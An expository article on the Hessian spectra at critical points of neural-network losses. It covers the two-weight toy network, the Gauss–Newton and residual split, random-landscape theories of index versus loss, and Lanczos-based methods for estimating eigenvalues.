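# Hessian spectra at critical points of neural-network losses

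## Critical points, the Hessian and its eigenvalues

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training searches for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. The *loss* is a single number, usually an average over the examples, that measures how badly the outputs miss. One can think of the loss as the height of a landscape over the space of all possible weights. This landscape is an ordinary surface when there are two weights, but nobody can picture it when there are a hundred million, so researchers use calculus to describe its shape around one point at a time.

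The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss, upward or downward, along a set of perpendicular directions. They matter most at critical points, where the gradient is zero, because training can stall there and the eigenvalues help to distinguish local minima from saddle points.

Since the mid-2010s, a popular argument has used the Hessian's eigenvalues to explain why training works. At a minimum, the loss cannot curve downward in any direction. The argument is that a network with millions of weights has millions of directions, so a critical point with high loss will almost always have some direction that leads down, and training will find it. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) describe the related work, which claims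 that these losses have no bad local minima and many saddle points, and warn that some of its evidence needs careful reading.

### Level ground and its curvature

The *gradient* of the loss is the vector of its first derivatives, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

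w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient, and η is the *step size*, or learning rate. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth downhill path called the *gradient flow*. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) presents gradient descent as a finite-step approximation to this path. Most practical training estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which adds noise.

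A *critical point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. The point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, and the gradient alone cannot settle which. For a small displacement v away from a critical point w*, the leading change in the loss comes from the Hessian H:

L(w* + v) ≈ L(w*) + ½ vᵀHv

An *eigenvector* of H is a direction u that H only scales or flips, so that Hu = λu, where the number λ is its *eigenvalue*. A Hessian is symmetric, so a network with M weights has M real eigenvalues (some may coincide), and their eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to each other. Moving a small distance s from a critical point along an eigenvector changes the loss by about ½λs², so the loss rises in both directions if λ is positive and falls in both if λ is negative. The set of all eigenvalues is the *spectrum*, and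 the largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*.

The *index* of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of its Hessian, and the *fractional index* is that number divided by the number of weights. In a 5,000-weight network, a critical point with 50 negative eigenvalues has a fractional index of 0.01. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) calls a critical point a *strict saddle* if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. This definition includes local maxima that curve downward, because descent needs only one direction that leads down.

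A critical point is *degenerate* if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue. The Hessian then doesn't determine whether the loss rises or falls along the corresponding eigenvector. For example, x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0, but the origin is a minimum of the first function and a saddle of the second. The saddle has no negative eigenvalue because the function decreases along the y-axis only through its fourth-order term.

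Degeneracy is normal in neural networks. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed the whole Hessian spectrum of a small network with about 5,000 weights, before and after training. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were much larger. Sagun and colleagues call the eigenvalues near zero the *bulk* and the few large ones the *outliers*. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, lists reports of the same skewed pattern across many architectures and datasets, and in related matrices.

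Many networks use activation functions with a kink, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. The second derivative does not exist at a kink. The Hessian of a network with 150 million weights has more than 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers estimate its spectrum from its products with chosen vectors instead of writing out the matrix.

### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and train it on a single example, with input 1 and target 1. Under squared loss,

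L = ½(ab − 1)²

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, measured the loss of several full-sized networks along straight lines through weight space and found that the two-weight network reproduced all the qualitative features they saw. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, also study products of weights, to understand how gradient descent behaves when its steps are large.

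The gradient, ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a), is zero only at the origin and on the curve ab = 1. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), a study of the learned scaling factors inside large language models, obtains the same two-by-two matrix for each coordinate of a simplified model, with a general target in place of 1.

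At the origin, the Hessian's diagonal entries are 0 and its off-diagonal entries are −1. Its eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so the origin is a strict saddle of index 1. The eigenvector for −1 points along the line a = b, where the loss is ½(a² − 1)² and falls from ½ to 0 as a grows from 0 to 1. The eigenvector for +1 points along the line a = −b, where the product ab moves away from its target and the loss rises.

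On the curve ab = 1 the loss is zero, so every point is a global minimum. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are 1, so its determinant, a²b² − 1, is zero. Its diagonal entries sum to a² + b², so the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. The other eigenvalue measures the curvature across the curve. It is 2 at (1, 1) and just over 100 at (10, 0.1), even though the network computes the same function at both points and fits perfectly.

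Gan (2026) proves in *Product-Stability* that for any smooth loss l applied to the product of two weights a and b, the sharpness at a minimum is l″ times (a² + b²). Multiplying one weight and dividing the other by the same number leaves the product unchanged, so a single valley contains minima of unbounded sharpness. Gan also cites earlier work by Dinh and others showing that a similar rescaling is possible in any network whose output scales in proportion when a layer's weights are multiplied by a positive number. Sharpness therefore depends on the chosen weights as well as on the function they compute.

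Goodfellow and colleagues describe the minima of such linear networks as one connected set, which is true when the network has two or more hidden units. With a single hidden unit, the curve ab = 1 has two separate branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them must cross a line where a or b is zero and the loss is ½, so a barrier separates these equally good solutions.

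### Splitting the Hessian in two

The eigenvalues of the two-weight network come from two different sources, and the same two sources exist in every network. Write the loss on one example as ℓ(f(w)), where f(w) is the network's output and ℓ compares it with the target. The chain rule gives the gradient, ℓ′(f)∇f. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

∇²L = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f

The piece containing the network's first derivatives, ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ, is called the *Gauss–Newton term*, and the piece containing its second derivatives, ℓ′(f) ∇²f, is called the *residual term*. For a whole dataset, each is averaged over the examples. Sagun and colleagues derive this for a single output. Arjevani gives the matching formula for several outputs, in which the matrix of the network's first derivatives replaces ∇f and the residual term becomes a sum over outputs.

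The Gauss–Newton term has no negative eigenvalues as long as ℓ is convex in the network's output, meaning that ℓ never curves downward as the output changes. For a single output, the term's curvature along any direction v in weight space is ℓ″(f)(∇f·v)². This is non-negative because convexity makes ℓ″(f) non-negative, and it stays non-negative when averaged over examples. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the result for every differentiable f, however nonlinear. Squared error and cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification and language modelling, are convex in the output, so the result covers most networks in use.

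Any negative eigenvalue of the full Hessian must then come from the residual term. For the squared loss ℓ = ½(f − y)², where y is the target, ℓ′(f) is the error f − y. If the network fits every example exactly, every error is zero, so the residual term vanishes whatever the network's second derivatives are. The Hessian at such a point equals the Gauss–Newton term, so it has no negative eigenvalues.

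The two-weight network has output ab, with first derivatives b and a. Both derivatives are zero at the origin, so the Gauss–Newton term is the zero matrix and both eigenvalues come from the residual term, which is weighted by an error of −1. On the valley floor the error is zero, so the residual term vanishes and the Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton term.

It is not settled how much the residual term of the Hessian matters in real networks. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites evidence that the Gauss–Newton term closely tracks the full Hessian during training, and gives this as the reason most optimisers that use curvature approximate only that term. Sagun and colleagues point out that at a critical point the average gradient is zero but the individual errors need not be, so dropping the residual term also requires assuming that the errors are uncorrelated with the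 network's second derivatives. Arjevani reports trained networks in which the residual term is not negligible.

### What one step of gradient descent does

Near a critical point w* the gradient is approximately H(w − w*). Putting this into the update rule gives

w_new − w* ≈ (I − ηH)(w − w*)

where I is the identity matrix. Now split the displacement w − w* into its components along the eigenvectors of H. The components do not mix. Each step multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by

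1 − ηλ

and after t steps the factor is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. Lee and colleagues use this calculation to explain why gradient descent does not settle at saddles.

If λ is positive and the step size η is small enough, the factor 1 − ηλ lies between 0 and 1, and the component shrinks geometrically. Larger steps make the factor negative, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other. Once ηλ exceeds 2, each jump is longer than the last, which limits the step size. If λ is zero, the factor is 1, and the component moves only because of the higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out. If λ is negative, the factor is greater than 1 and the component grows. When λ is close to zero, this growth is slow at first because each step adds only a small percentage.

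For the two-weight network with a step size of 0.1, the factors are as follows.

| Critical point (a, b) | Loss | Eigenvalues | Factors per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | ½ | −1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0.9 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 0.8 |
| (2, ½) | 0 | 0 and 4.25 | 1 and 0.575 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0 and 100.01 | 1 and about −9 |

Suppose training starts at (0.01, 0), very near the saddle. After twenty steps, the component along a = b has grown nearly sevenfold and the component along a = −b has shrunk to about an eighth, so the weights are moving toward the valley. Training reaches the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line a = −b, and a random start has zero probability of doing so. A step size that works well at (1, 1) drives the weights away from (10, 0.1), although both are perfect solutions.

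All of this treats the Hessian as constant while the weights move. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how long such an approximation stays accurate in a language model with 150 million weights. At checkpoints along the training run, they replaced the loss with a quadratic built from the Gauss–Newton term and continued training on it. From checkpoints late in the run, the quadratic predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% over the next 5 to 10% of training. From checkpoints in the first half, when the landscape around the weights is changing fast, it stopped being accurate within the next 2% of training.

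### Near critical points, seldom at them

The definitions above assume a gradient of exactly zero, which trained networks rarely reach. Sagun and colleagues found that after long training the gradients were small but well above rounding error, and that some eigenvalues were still negative. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, checked whether the loss curved upward between one training step and the next. On average it did for the language model GPT-2, but for an image classifier trained on ImageNet it curved downward on average throughout training.

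When each example has one definite label, cross-entropy loss approaches zero only as the outputs go to infinity, so a network that classifies every example correctly can keep lowering its loss without reaching a zero-loss minimum. Frye and colleagues report that even algorithms designed to find critical points often stop where the gradient is not zero. Most published spectra therefore come from points that are at best near a critical point, and some, such as those of Meterez and colleagues, come from checkpoints in the middle of training.

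The difference can change the sign of an eigenvalue. In the two-weight network, suppose training stops at (1.05, 1.05), slightly past the valley floor. The loss is about 0.005 and a minimum with zero loss is less than 0.1 away, yet the eigenvalues are 2.31 and −0.10. If training instead stops equally far short of the floor, at (0.95, 0.95), the eigenvalues are 1.71 and 0.10. The sign of the small eigenvalue comes from the residual term, and so depends on the sign of the remaining error. A small negative eigenvalue in a trained network may therefore indicate a saddle, or only that training stopped slightly to one side of a minimum.

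## Index and loss in random landscapes

The two-weight network has one saddle and a valley of minima, so one can check by hand that the loss decreases in some direction from its only critical point with high loss. Nobody can list the critical points of a network with millions of weights. The argument that those with high loss are saddles therefore began with randomly generated landscapes, for which one can calculate the average properties of critical points. Bray and Dean (2006) did this calculation in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, motivated by glasses, disordered magnets and string theory rather than neural networks.

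The landscape is a *Gaussian random field*, a random function F of N variables whose heights at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The average height is zero, and the correlation between the heights at two points depends only on the distance between them, so the field has the same statistics at every point and in every direction. The height, which physicists call the energy, stands in for the loss, and N stands in for the number of weights.

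### Counting critical points with the Kac–Rice formula

For a function of one variable, the *Kac–Rice formula* gives the number of critical points as

∫ δ(F′(x)) |F″(x)| dx

where δ is an infinitely narrow spike of area 1, located at zero. Wherever the slope F′ crosses zero, the spike contributes 1/|F″|, because a slope that changes quickly stays near zero only briefly. The factor |F″| cancels this, and each critical point counts exactly once. With N variables, the gradient replaces the slope and the determinant of the Hessian replaces F″:

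∫ δ(∇F(x)) |det H(x)| dx

One can count only the critical points with a given height and index by restricting the integral to them. Alessandro Pacco's PhD thesis, *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), notes that one can sort critical points by index this way in most situations.

For a random field, we want the average number of critical points. Every location is statistically alike, so the integral reduces to the volume times an average at a single point. Bray and Dean also use the fact that the gradient at a point is independent of the height and the Hessian there. The problem then reduces to finding the average size of the determinant of one random symmetric matrix, given the height and the number of negative eigenvalues. The answers have the form exp(NΣ), where Σ is the *complexity*. The expected number of critical points grows exponentially with N if Σ is positive, and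 there are almost surely none if Σ is negative.

The average number of critical points can be misleading, because a few rare landscapes with enormous numbers of them can dominate it. Physicists compare it with the *quenched* complexity, which averages the logarithm of the count and describes a typical landscape.

### A semicircle that slides with the loss

When N is large, the Hessian's eigenvalues at a typical critical point fill out a semicircle. Their density at λ is proportional to √(R² − (λ − c)²), where c is the centre and R the radius. The radius depends on how rough the field is and is the same at every height. The centre moves in proportion to the height. In Bray and Dean's formulas,

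c/R = h/h_c

where h is the height of the critical point and h_c, a negative number, is the *critical energy*. At average height the semicircle straddles zero. Lower down it slides to the right, and at h_c its left edge reaches zero.

The semicircle shifts because height and curvature are negatively correlated in such a field. A point far below the average probably has higher values around it in every direction, which raises all the eigenvalues together.

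The fractional index is the share of the semicircle's area to the left of zero. Writing s for c/R, the area works out as

fractional index = (arccos s − s√(1 − s²)) / π

| Shift of the centre, s = c/R | Fractional index | Negative eigenvalues among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average height) | 0.50 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | about 196,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | about 18,700 |
| 0.99 | 0.0006 | about 600 |
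| 1 (critical energy) | 0 | none, to leading order |

Above the average height the index goes on rising, until at −h_c every eigenvalue is negative and the typical critical point is a maximum.

Just above the critical energy the index follows a power law:

fractional index ≈ (4√2 / 3π) |(h − h_c)/h_c|^(3/2) ≈ 0.60 |(h − h_c)/h_c|^(3/2)

The exponent is 3/2 because the semicircle's density rises from its edge like a square root, and the area under a square root up to a distance d is proportional to d^(3/2). At 10% above the critical energy, the approximation gives 0.0190 for the fraction of negative eigenvalues, and the exact value is 0.0187. At s = 0.99, the most negative eigenvalue is about a hundredth of R in size, so a critical point this near the bottom has hundreds of downhill directions among a million, all of them nearly flat.

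In the strong form of the argument, height determines index, and critical points that depart noticeably from the curve are exponentially rare in N. High minima can still be numerous in absolute terms. Bray and Dean found that most minima lie at an energy generally above the critical energy h_c, where they are a tiny minority among saddles. For a field with correlation function f(x) = 1/√(1 + x), their formulas put the most common height of minima halfway between the average height and h_c. The typical critical point at that height is a saddle with a fractional index of 0.196, but a large enough region still contains exponentially many minima there.

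### Why eigenvalues are not coin flips

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) brought Bray and Dean's result to machine learning. It describes the sliding semicircle and also gives a shorter intuition. An eigenvalue of a large Gaussian random matrix is positive or negative with probability ½, so as N grows it becomes exponentially unlikely that all the eigenvalues have the same sign. The popular version of the argument keeps only this intuition. If the signs are independent coin flips, a fraction 2⁻ᴺ of critical points are minima.

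The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix repel each other, so their signs don't behave like independent coin flips. Their joint probability density contains the factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, which vanishes when two eigenvalues coincide. For a two-by-two Gaussian matrix, the chance that both eigenvalues are positive is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for two independent coins. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treat the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line that repel each other while a force pulls them toward zero. Making every eigenvalue positive means squeezing all the charges into the right half of the line. The energy this takes grows with the number of pairs, so for a large N-by-N matrix the probability falls as exp(−0.2747 N²), much faster than the 2^−N of independent coins.

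If Hessians at critical points were plain Gaussian matrices, minima would be far rarer than 2⁻ᴺ. In Bray and Dean's random field, however, the Hessian's diagonal entries are correlated, and it behaves like a plain Gaussian matrix plus a single random number x times the identity. Changing x shifts all the eigenvalues equally and preserves the gaps between them, so eigenvalue repulsion does not make the shift less likely. For every eigenvalue to be positive, only x has to be unusual. The standard deviation of x is R/(2√N), and x has to reach about R, which happens with probability of order e^(−2N). The determinant in the Kac–Rice formula increases the weight of these matrices by a factor of order e^N because they have fewer eigenvalues near zero, so about one critical point in e^N is a minimum.

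For N = 100, the share of critical points that are minima is, to leading order, about 10⁻³⁰ if eigenvalue signs are independent coin flips, 10⁻¹¹⁹³ for a plain Gaussian matrix, and 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the random field. The coin-flip estimate is much closer to the field's value than the random-matrix estimate is, but only by coincidence, since it ignores both eigenvalue repulsion and the shift of the spectrum.

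The share of minima among all critical points reveals little about where training will end, because it ignores the loss and gradient descent does not sample critical points evenly. Minima are rare overall because most critical points lie near the average height, where the semicircle is centred on zero. Below the critical energy, almost every critical point is a minimum. Simulations of glasses had found that the index rises linearly with energy, not as the 3/2 power that Bray and Dean derived for Gaussian landscapes. They suggested that the glass landscape may differ from a Gaussian one, or that the simulations, which start from a system in equilibrium, reach a biased sample of critical points.

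### A network as a spin glass

Dauphin and colleagues tested the curve on small networks, using methods that need separate scrutiny, but they had no theoretical reason to expect a network to resemble a Gaussian field. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues tried to supply one in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2015) by mapping the loss of a ReLU network to the energy of a *spherical spin glass*, a physics model of a magnet whose parts interact with random strengths.

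They begin by writing the network's output as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. It contributes the input times the product of the weights along it, provided that every ReLU on the way is active. With H layers of weights, the output is a polynomial of degree H whose terms switch on and off. Under five assumptions the loss then becomes, up to constants,

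Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) · w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where each X is an independent normal random number, the sum runs over all choices of H weights from a set of Λ, and the weights lie on a sphere. This too is a Gaussian random function, and mathematicians had already counted its critical points with the Kac–Rice formula.

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| Every path has its own independent, normally distributed input | In a network, one input feeds every path that starts from it, and real data are not normal |
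| Paths switch on at random, with equal probability, whatever the input | A ReLU switches off *because of* the input. Averaging over random switches leaves a function that is linear in the input |
| A small set of distinct weights can stand in for all of them | The mapping needs far more redundancy than Choromanska and colleagues cite evidence for |
| Every product of H distinct weights occurs about equally often | The same weight values would have to recur in every layer |
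| The sum of squared weights is fixed | Ordinary training lets it change |

The mapping to a spin glass requires a network's weights to be highly redundant. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 units and one output has 300,500 weights and 25 million paths. The number Λ of distinct weights in the spin glass is the H-th root of the number of paths, here the cube root, which is about 292. Choromanska and colleagues cite work in which up to 95% of a network's weights were redundant, which would leave about 15,000 here.

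The labels also drop out of the problem, so the resulting landscape describes a network with nothing to learn. Under the absolute loss, the labels end up in an additive constant, and under the hinge loss they vanish because the random output is symmetric about zero.

For the spin-glass model, Choromanska and colleagues define an *energy barrier* at −ΛE∞, where E∞ = 2√((H − 1)/H). Above it, a critical point is a saddle of high index with overwhelming probability. All the critical points whose index stays bounded as the network grows lie in a band between the barrier and the global minimum. The lowest layer of this band contains only minima, the next contains only minima and saddles of index 1, the next adds saddles of index 2, and so on up to the barrier. Inside the band, minima outnumber the saddles of any fixed positive index by a factor that grows exponentially with Λ.

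The band widens with depth. For three layers of weights, the formulas give a global minimum of −1.657Λ and a barrier at −1.633Λ. The barrier is only 1.5% of the way up from the global minimum to the average loss, so every minimum in the band is nearly as good as the best one. For ten layers, the figures are about −2.14Λ and −1.90Λ, which puts the barrier 11% of the way up. The claim that all minima are about equally good therefore weakens as the network gets deeper, even within the model.

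Choromanska and colleagues say their assumptions may be unrealistic, and they only conjecture that gradient descent ends up in the band. Eleven years later, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe the independence and redundancy assumptions as unverified for practical architectures. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) replaces the ReLU with other activation functions, and Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, reports that the count of critical points stays the same on the logarithmic scale. The choice of activation function strongly affects how well real networks train, so a count that ignores it probably misses much of what makes training easy or hard.

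### A Wishart matrix plus a Wigner matrix

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, start from the Hessian instead of the loss. They replace each of the Hessian's two parts, the Gauss–Newton term and the residual term, with the random matrix it most resembles.

Under squared loss, the Gauss–Newton term is a matrix of first derivatives multiplied by its own transpose and averaged over the examples. If the derivatives are independent normal numbers, this is a *Wishart matrix*. Its eigenvalues are never negative, and their distribution depends on φ, the number of weights divided by the number of examples. If φ is below 1, they all lie between (1 − √φ)² and (1 + √φ)², in units where the derivatives have variance 1. Pennington and Bahri model the residual term as a *Wigner matrix*, a symmetric matrix with independent entries, whose eigenvalues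 form a semicircle centred on zero. Because the errors weight this term, its entries grow with them. At a critical point with loss ε, the semicircle has radius 2√(2ε).

To combine the two spectra they assume that the matrices are *free*, which roughly means that the eigenvectors of one point in random directions relative to those of the other. The spectrum of the sum then depends only on the two separate spectra, and it follows from a cubic equation. At zero loss there is only the Wishart matrix and no negative eigenvalue. As the loss rises, the semicircle smears the spectrum out until its lower edge reaches zero, at

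ε_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2)) / 16

This critical loss is 0.125 when there are far more examples than weights, 0.044 when φ = ¼, 0.011 when φ = ½, and zero when φ = 1. Just above the critical loss, the fractional index again grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from it, because this spectrum also ends in a square-root edge and any spectrum with such an edge would produce that exponent. The exponent therefore cannot show which of the two models fits a network better.

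At high loss, the index rises to 1 in Bray and Dean's model but approaches ½ in Pennington and Bahri's, because the residual term dominates and its semicircular spectrum stays centred on zero, while the Gauss–Newton term can only raise eigenvalues. Pennington and Bahri's model describes networks trained on squared loss better. It also includes the number of examples, which has no counterpart in Bray and Dean's Gaussian field.

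Pennington and Bahri assume that the weights and data are independent normal random variables, but training makes the weights depend on the data and on each other. They also model the residual term of the Hessian as a Wigner matrix. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, however, the output's second derivative with respect to two weights in the same layer is zero wherever it exists, so whole blocks of the matrix are zero. Pennington and Bahri treat this case separately.

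Freeness is doubtful because the Gauss–Newton and residual terms depend on the same weights and examples. In the two-weight network, the gradient of the output, (b, a), is an eigenvector of the Gauss–Newton term. When a = b, it is also an eigenvector of the residual term, so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors.

The model's most serious problem is its assumption that the errors are independent of the derivatives. At a critical point, the first derivatives weighted by the errors must sum to zero. If there are more weights than examples, random derivative vectors are linearly independent, so the sum can be zero only if every error is zero. In this case, the model's assumptions rule out any critical point with positive loss. Applied anyway with ten weights per example, the formulas predict that about 45% of the eigenvalues are negative at a loss just above zero. The predicted curve of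 index against loss therefore means little for the many modern networks that have more weights than examples.

Arjevani's broader objection also applies to Bray and Dean's field and the spin glass. Such theories assume a family of random matrices, or derive one from a probabilistic model, but do not explain what determines the spectrum at a particular critical point of a particular network. These smooth spectra lack the few very large eigenvalues of a trained network, which other random-matrix theories address.

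### Replies with weaker assumptions

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, accept that the Gaussian premise is false, citing experiments showing that the Hessians of real networks do not resemble Gaussian random matrices. They instead look for properties that many kinds of random matrices share, whatever the distribution of their entries.

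One such property is that eigenvectors spread evenly over all the coordinates. Baskerville and colleagues prove that, given a precise form of this property and some technical conditions, the rule for adding spectra still holds when neither matrix is Gaussian. The two matrices must still be unrelated. In their test on 500-by-500 matrices with uniformly distributed entries, the predicted spectra matched the actual ones. They apply the rule to the Hessian of the true loss and the noise from using a finite batch of examples, which is a different split from Pennington and Bahri's.

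For a wide class of random matrices, Ben Arous, Bourgade and McKenna found the exponential growth rate of the average determinant in the Kac–Rice formula when every eigenvalue is positive. Baskerville and colleagues show that the rate is the same with k negative eigenvalues, as long as k/N tends to zero as N grows. This is because changing the sign of a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues leaves the overall shape of the spectrum as it was, and the determinant depends mainly on that shape. Saddles of low index therefore do not outnumber minima on the exponential scale, but they could still be a million or N¹⁰ times as numerous, because such factors disappear when one divides the logarithm of the count by N and lets N grow.

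Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, prove the corresponding result for flat Gaussian fields like Bray and Dean's. The expected number of critical points grows at the same exponential rate for every fixed index, including index 0 (minima). Among critical points below a sufficiently low level, the rate falls as the index rises, so minima are the most numerous.

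The saddles that vastly outnumber minima have a fixed fraction of negative eigenvalues and occur at high loss. Near the lowest loss values, where training spends most of its time, random landscapes have either comparable numbers of minima and low-index saddles, on the exponential scale, or more minima. The popular argument from counting critical points therefore does not guarantee that a critical point there has a descent direction.

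Baskerville and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is far from a theorem about networks. They assume that the Kac–Rice formula applies to the loss, which they say would be extremely hard to prove in any generality, and that the Hessian determinants behave as in the solvable cases. Under these assumptions, they argue that the mass of Hessian eigenvalues near zero makes the determinant exponentially small, and therefore also the expected number of critical points. In their account, critical points occur only where the gradient of the true loss is close to zero, which excludes most of weight space.

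In *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026) replace the Gaussian landscape with a loss summed over data examples. They study *phase retrieval*, the problem of recovering a hidden vector from measurements that have lost their signs. The model has one layer and normally distributed inputs, so it is far from a deep network, but it does include a signal to learn. They count critical points with a version of the Kac–Rice formula, at the level of rigour usual in theoretical physics. They also ran gradient descent in 512 dimensions, and the Hessian spectra at the minima where it got stuck agreed closely with their predictions.

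The hidden vector changes the count of low-index saddles. With enough examples per dimension, the expected number of local minima drops to zero, but the expected number of critical points with a vanishing fraction of negative eigenvalues keeps growing exponentially at any finite ratio of examples to dimensions. In this problem, low-index saddles therefore do outnumber minima exponentially. The difference comes from a single eigenvalue, which separates from the rest of the spectrum and turns negative as examples accumulate. Its eigenvector points towards the hidden vector, so a point that would otherwise be a minimum gains one descent direction, which leads towards the solution. From a random start, gradient descent began to succeed at about the number of examples where this happens to typical minima, although the count still allows for exponentially many other minima at that stage.

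## Finding critical points and measuring their spectra

Testing the random-landscape predictions on a real network requires finding its critical points and computing the Hessian's eigenvalues at them. Both steps are hard because networks are so large. A network with 3 million weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 9 trillion entries, which would take up 36 terabytes at four bytes each. The computation needed to find every eigenvalue of a stored matrix also grows as the cube of its width.

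### A spectrum without the matrix

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector doesn't require the matrix itself. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v:

Hv = d/dε ∇L(w + εv), evaluated at ε = 0

Training software computes gradients by *automatic differentiation*, which applies the chain rule to each operation, and it can differentiate the gradient along v in the same way. The result, a *Hessian-vector product*, is exact up to rounding and takes only a few times as much computation as a gradient. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) credits the method to Pearlmutter and describes the computation as proportional to the number of examples times the number of weights. In the two-weight network, the gradient at (ε, ε) is (ε³ − ε, ε³ − ε), and its derivative with respect to ε is (−1, −1) at the origin. So the product of H with v = (1, 1) is −v,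 which agrees with the eigenvalue of −1 found earlier.

Repeated products with H find its extreme eigenvalues. Each time a random vector is multiplied by H, its component along each eigenvector is scaled by that eigenvector's λ, so the component with the largest |λ| soon dominates. This method, *power iteration*, keeps only the latest vector, whereas *Lanczos iteration* keeps them all. Lanczos iteration starts from a random unit vector q₁. At each step it computes Hqⱼ, subtracts the components along all the vectors so far, and rescales the remainder to length 1 to get qⱼ₊₁. After m steps, the numbers qᵢᵀHqⱼ form a small m-by-m matrix T, which is zero except on its main diagonal and the two adjacent diagonals. The eigenvalues of T, called *Ritz values*, take little computation to find.

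The largest and smallest Ritz values are the greatest and least curvatures along any direction in the span of the m vectors. All Ritz values therefore lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, and the outermost ones converge to those extremes first. Storing a hundred Lanczos vectors for 3 million weights takes 1.2 gigabytes. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less orthogonal, and T then contains spurious copies of the same eigenvalue. *Flatness is a False Friend* avoids this by reorthogonalizing the vectors at every step, on networks with tens of millions of weights.

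*Stochastic Lanczos quadrature* uses the same iteration to estimate the whole spectrum. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) explains it for a machine-learning audience, and *PyHessian* (2019) applies it as well. The target is the density of eigenvalues near each value t, slightly blurred:

φ(t) = (1/M) Σ g(t − λᵢ)

where M is the number of weights and g is a narrow bell curve. Now draw a random vector v with M independent normal entries of variance 1/M. Its squared component along each eigenvector uᵢ averages 1/M, so the sum

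Σ g(t − λᵢ)(v·uᵢ)²

averages exactly φ(t). The sum still has M terms, but one Lanczos run started from v approximates it with m terms. The Ritz values replace the eigenvalues, and the squared first entry of each eigenvector of T gives the weight. This is a form of Gaussian quadrature, and it would be exact if g were a polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. Averaging over several random vectors reduces the noise.

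Blurring the spectrum can inflate the index. If 90% of a network's eigenvalues are exactly zero, the blurred density puts half of them, 45% of the total, below zero. The plot still shows the overall shape and the outliers well, but it doesn't distinguish small negative eigenvalues from zeros. Counting negative eigenvalues requires computing all the eigenvalues, which limits the method to small networks, and rounding errors still make a threshold necessary. Frye and colleagues count an eigenvalue as negative only if it is below −0.00001.

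### Newton's method as a search for saddles

Dauphin and colleagues chose networks small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. They shrank the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10 to 10 by 10 pixels. To find critical points they used Newton's method, which is poorly suited to training because it can converge to saddle points as well as minima, but is useful here for that reason.

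Newton's method treats the gradient as changing linearly near the current weights, ∇L(w + p) ≈ ∇L(w) + Hp, and chooses the step p that would make it zero:

p = −H⁻¹∇L(w)

Near a critical point w*, the gradient is about H(w − w*). Newton's method divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of H by its eigenvalue λ, so the step is about −(w − w*), which leads straight to w*. Gradient descent moves away from w* along eigenvectors with negative λ, but dividing by λ reverses the direction along those eigenvectors. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014) conclude in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* that saddles attract Newton's method.

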